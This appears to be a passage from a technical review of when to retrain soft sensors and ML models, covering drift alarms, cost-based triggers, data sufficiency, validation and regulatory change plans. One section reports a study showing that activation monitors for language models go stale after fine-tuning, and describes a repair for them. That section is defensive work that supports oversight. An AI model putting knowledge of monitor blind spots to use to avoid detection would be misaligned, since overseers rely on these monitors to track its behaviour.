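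The prediction is a weighted average of the networks' outputs. Each network's weight is proportional to 1/T², where T² measures how far the current inputs are from the data used to fit that network. If two networks have T² values of 5 and 45, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Calculating the weights requires only the inputs, so a control system can also use this method to plan ahead.

The correction comes from a Gaussian process, a method that predicts a value from similar past cases. It learns from the last two to four hours of data and forecasts the next error from the four latest errors and the networks' recent predictions.

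The first network was trained on heat demands between 100 and 300 kW per customer. On a test day in the same range, its fit was 71.2%, where 100% is a perfect match, and neither chart raised an alarm. When demand rose to 150–350 kW, as it might in winter, the fit fell to 26.3%. Both charts raised an alarm, and the rule correctly indicated that a second network was needed. The researchers then tested the full procedure on two days, one in each demand range.

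| Model | Fit over the two days |
|---|---|
| First network alone | 48.6% |
| Second network alone | 42.0% |
| One network trained on both weeks | 42.1% |
| Plain average of the two networks | 54.1% |
| Two networks weighted by distance | 69.5% |
| Gaussian process alone, on recent data | 67.8% |
| Two weighted networks with the correction | 92.9% |

Weighting by distance clearly helped. The comparison with full retraining is less convincing, because a network with twice the data did worse than the first network. That may reflect how this one network was trained, not a general weakness of pooling the data. The 92.9% also depends on getting new outcomes every five minutes. A plant with four laboratory results a day would need six days to collect the 24 outcomes the correction needs before it can start. The study doesn't compare the Gaussian process with the simplest alternative, adding the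 last error to the next prediction.

The trigger is too sensitive as written. A day has 288 samples, and 0.27% of 288 is 0.78, so a single value above the limit fails the batch. If samples are independent and the limit is exact, 1 − 0.9973²⁸⁸ = 54% of normal days would fail. Two-day batches would still fail 46% of the time, because the rule allows no margin above the expected number of exceedances.

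The input check has the same flaw. With one network in service and independent charts, 29% of normal days would lead to an unnecessary second network and 25% to a complete restart. These percentages are calculated from the published rule, and Boca de Giuli and colleagues do not report them. Readings five minutes apart are correlated, which bunches the exceedances into fewer days, and the study's one normal test day passed. Failing a day only at the fourth exceedance would reduce the rate to 0.8% under the same assumptions.

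The restart also has no check for a plant fault. A leaking pipe or a failed flow meter would produce large errors with familiar inputs, so the rule would discard every good network and train a new one on data from the faulty plant. The tests never triggered a restart.

After the second network joined, the control limit for the errors rose from 187.5 to 1,027. For 17 normally distributed errors, it would be about 38. An error must now lie 32 standard deviations from the reference mean, as measured by T², to count as abnormal, up from 14. The higher limit matches the ensemble's errors in the reference data, but a chart with a limit this high will detect only very large failures.

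### Schedules, alarms and costs

A simple calculation shows when an alarm is a better trigger than a schedule. Suppose a refit costs C, changes occur r times a day on average, and each costs L a day until the next refit. Refitting every T days costs on average

C/T + rLT/2 per day,

which is lowest at T = √(2C/(rL)). If the engineer instead refits at every alarm, d days after a real change and once every F days by mistake, the cost is

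r(C + Ld) + C/F per day.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) uses illustrative figures of about $1,000 for C, the cost of a refit in engineering time and deployment risk, and $500 a day for L, the cost of a stale forecast. With one change every 100 days, the best schedule is a refit every 20 days, which costs $100 a day. Refitting when an alarm sounds costs $35 a day if the alarm has a three-day delay and a false alarm every 100 days. With a ten-day delay and a false alarm every 20 days, it costs $110 a day, which is more than the schedule.

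Katz's own rule weighs the evidence at each moment. Refit when

P(shift) > cost of a refit / cost of waiting if there was a shift.

If the engineer expects a stale model to stay in use for ten days, waiting costs $5,000 and the threshold is 20%. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, writes the threshold in the equivalent form c_churn/(c_churn + c_wait), where c_wait is the extra cost of waiting compared with refitting. Here c_wait is $4,000, so the threshold is again 1,000/(1,000 + 4,000) = 20%. Using the full $5,000 as c_wait would incorrectly give 17%.

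The second of these papers tested triggers on a simulated regression with 200 periods per run. A shadow model learned from every period while the deployed model stayed frozen, and each trigger received a total penalty that combined refits with the accuracy lost relative to the shadow model. The simplest trigger refitted the deployed model when the two models differed by more than a tuned threshold, after allowing for the deployed model's age. On average, its penalty was 0.68 times that of a tuned schedule, and it was lower in all 72 settings with a shift. Its penalty was about the same as that of a tuned CUSUM (0.98 times).

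A trigger that directly compared the expected loss from waiting with the cost of a refit did worse. It still beat the schedule in 67 settings, but it beat the CUSUM in only 6, and its cost was 16% higher on average. This is probably because it counts the loss over only one period. If waiting loses 0.05 per period and a refit costs 0.08, this trigger never leads to a refit, even though waiting two periods loses 0.10. Katz notes that a full solution would include the value of later periods.

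In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) fit a small regression to the error rates of past models on later data. They use it to forecast the error of the current model and of models not yet trained, and add up the cost over the remaining periods. They refit if the 95th percentile of that total is lower with a refit than without one. The table shows their results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. ADWIN is a detector that raises an alarm when two parts of a recent window differ by more than chance allows. Perfect foresight means choosing the best refits after seeing all the data.

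| Trigger | Expensive refits: number, total cost | Cheap refits: number, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0, 3.27 | 1.0, 2.47 |
| Forecast of total cost | 0.1, 2.69 | 2.5, 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0, 2.68 | 5.6, 1.93 |

The detector refits equally often whatever a refit costs, which is too often when refits are expensive and too rarely when they are cheap. The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, but it needs several past models and their later error rates, which a plant with its first soft sensor doesn't have.

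Regol and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of worthwhile refits, T − √(α/L). Here T is the number of periods ahead, α is the cost of a refit divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong, and L is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. With T = 10, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the bound is about 0.5, so no refit is worthwhile.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) makes the strongest case for a plain schedule. It compares triggers in 3,933 runs of a linear classifier, with 5, 10 or 20 refits allowed per run. The table gives accuracy on simulated data after the drift began, with the model frozen between refits.

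| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN on the errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never refit | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The alarms lost mainly because they used their refit budget badly. When refits took effect quickly, the error trigger used about 12 refits before the drift and none after it. ADWIN barely reacted to gradual drift. But the error trigger's threshold was 27%, only about one standard deviation above the normal error rate of 23.8%, since chance alone gives a window of 200 cases a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A healthy model would exceed that threshold about 14% of the time. Dasari's result shows how much harm a badly set limit can do. It doesn't show that alarms are generally worse than schedules, and Katz's result with a tuned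 CUSUM suggests they aren't.

Slow deployment also changes how scheduled and error-triggered refits compare. In Dasari's setup, no refit could start while another was in progress. Refits were due every 500 steps but took 520 steps to train and deploy, so the schedule skipped every other one and ran 10 instead of the planned 20. With this delay, the error trigger's accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49% to 72%, because having to wait for each refit to finish kept it from wasting its refit budget.

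When the linear model also learned from every outcome, the choice of trigger hardly mattered. On the simulated data, its accuracy was about 77% with any trigger and also with no refits, well above that of the best frozen model. This result assumes that the true outcome arrives right after each prediction. The simulation also contained no sensor faults or bad laboratory values, which are the main reason not to learn from every outcome in a plant.

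Other recent results suggest that most models need fewer refits than they get. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models trained on many time series at once stayed accurate with infrequent periodic refits, although forecasts of a range of outcomes needed slightly more frequent refits than single-value forecasts. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) used an entropy-based measure of drift to decide when to retrain. On simulated, financial and web-traffic data, this method performed nearly as well as daily retraining with a small fraction of the refits. It did much worse on heart recordings, because the relation between signal and diagnosis had changed in a way the measure barely detected.

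Some systems refit only after several detectors agree. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) requires agreement from three of its four detectors. These are a rolling error measure, tests on the inputs, an autoencoder of the forecast errors, and a CUSUM of the same errors. On retail sales data with artificially added drift, this method detected 98% of cases, with a 3% false alarm rate and a median delay of five days.

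Three of these four detectors use the same errors, so they tend to alarm together. If all four were independent and each had a 10% false alarm rate, three or more would raise false alarms together on 0.4% of checks. If the three error detectors always alarmed together, that figure would be 10%. Still, with this vote, a change in the inputs alone can never trigger a refit.

The evidence favours an alarm based on prediction errors, with a limit set on held-out data, plus infrequent scheduled updates to catch what the alarm misses. Dasari leaves this combination to future work and does not test its benefit.

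### How much new data to wait for

An alarm often comes long before there is enough new data for a refit. For a linear model with p coefficients and noise variance σ², fitting to n new outcomes adds roughly

σ²p/(n − p − 1)

to the mean squared error, because the coefficients are uncertain. The refit helps only when this is smaller than the squared error that the old model's staleness adds. In the distillation soft sensor of Chen and colleagues, refitting lowered the root mean squared error from 0.750 to 0.644, so staleness added about 0.148 to the mean square. With five coefficients and σ² of about 0.415, a refit on new outcomes alone breaks even at about 20. That is exactly the number of new samples they used, which explains why they needed to add 20 older ones.

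For more complex models there is no such formula, and trying a refit at every step is expensive. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, estimate the necessary amount from the new readings alone, without refitting or knowing any outcomes. Their method, CALIPER, relies on the idea that in a system with regular dynamics, similar states lead to similar next states. After an alarm it does the following with each new reading:

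1. It predicts the newest reading from the one before, using a linear regression on the earlier pairs of successive readings since the alarm.
2. It repeats this with several values of θ, giving each earlier pair the weight exp(−θr), where r is its scaled distance from the present state. A larger θ relies more on close neighbours.
3. It checks that the effective number of neighbours at the largest θ is at least a set multiple of d + 1, where d is the number of variables.
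4. It calls for a refit once the accumulated prediction error never rises as θ increases.

If nearby states predict better than distant ones, the readings cover the new dynamics densely enough to learn from. On four kinds of data, including the Tennessee Eastman process, the method matched or beat using the best fixed amount of new data for three types of model. The method is designed for sudden changes. It does not check whether the plant is healthy, and a sticking valve can have very regular dynamics and would pass the test, so the engineer has to rule out a fault before using the method.

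### Testing the new model and keeping the old one

Before a refit, the engineer should check the new records as carefully as the original reference data. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020), a process guide from the car industry, recommends writing down the range, format and tolerable number of missing values for every input, and setting aside production data that break these requirements for someone to examine. It also recommends version control for data. An engineer who later learns that a sensor was broken in May can then find every model trained on May's readings.

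The new model needs testing on old conditions as well as new ones. A model fitted to winter data may predict well in winter but fail in June, as the second heating network did on the mixed test. The test should use outcomes from each condition that were left out of the refit, and report results for each condition separately, because an average can hide poor performance in a rare condition.

Comparing the two models on the same new cases takes far fewer cases than testing them on separate ones. Suppose the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the old model has an extra offset of 0.1 that the new one has removed. On the same outcomes, the difference in squared error reaches 2.33 standard errors after about 87 cases, or three weeks at four results a day. With separate outcomes, each model would need about 430. The plant can keep using the old model while the new one runs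 in the background.

The old model should remain available after the switch, together with its charts, limits and reference data, because using it with the new model's charts would produce meaningless alarms. Being able to switch back matters most when the new fitting data turns out to have contained a fault, because the old model was fitted without that fault.

### Rebuilding the charts

After a refit, the engineer has to recompute the charts that depend on the model, which are those of PLS latent variables, network features, prediction errors and gradients. A PCA chart of the raw inputs doesn't involve the soft sensor, so it stays valid as long as the plant's normal operation is the same.

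Input charts are ready sooner than error charts. A plant with hourly readings collects 100 inputs in about four days, but 100 laboratory results, at four a day, take 25 days. Until then, the error chart needs wider limits because its reference set is small.

For a chart of network features, the engineer can run the stored reference inputs through the new network and recompute the mean and covariance. This requires no new outcomes, but the engineer must have kept the inputs, not just their old features.

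Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how well monitors work after a model is updated if they are not rebuilt. The monitors were linear classifiers that use a language model's internal features to flag harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations or requests that the model should refuse. Duan trained them on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and ran the unchanged monitors on the updated models. The study counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and a monitor with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

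| Update to the language model | Monitors with a large drop | Unusable monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on top of quantisation (QLoRA) | 54% | 14% |

Monitors for private information degraded the most, with a large drop in performance in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal monitors. Monitors retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the features had usually changed but still carried the monitored information.

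Duan therefore tried a repair that needs no labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new features to the old ones, and gives the mapped features to the unchanged monitor. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 were stale, and the method repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient because recovering half of the lost performance counted as a repair, but the monitors for private information returned to an AUROC of 0.85–0.86, close to the original 0.855. The study covers only two fairly small models, and many of its cases share the same prompts and updates. Still, a stale monitor is easy to miss in service because it keeps producing scores.

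The repair can hide a problem from the drift charts if the fitting prompts come from a period when something was already wrong, because the map can remove the effect of the problem along with the effect of the update. The engineer should fit the map on stored reference inputs, just as for a T² chart.

### Updates agreed in advance

Some models need a regulator's permission to change. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing each update, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can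 then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. A hospital scanner's software could be retrained on data from a new type of detector, for instance, if the updated model passes the agreed tests on both old and new detectors. A new intended use would fall outside the plan. Because the manufacturer has to choose the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, it can't lower the standard later to pass a disappointing update.
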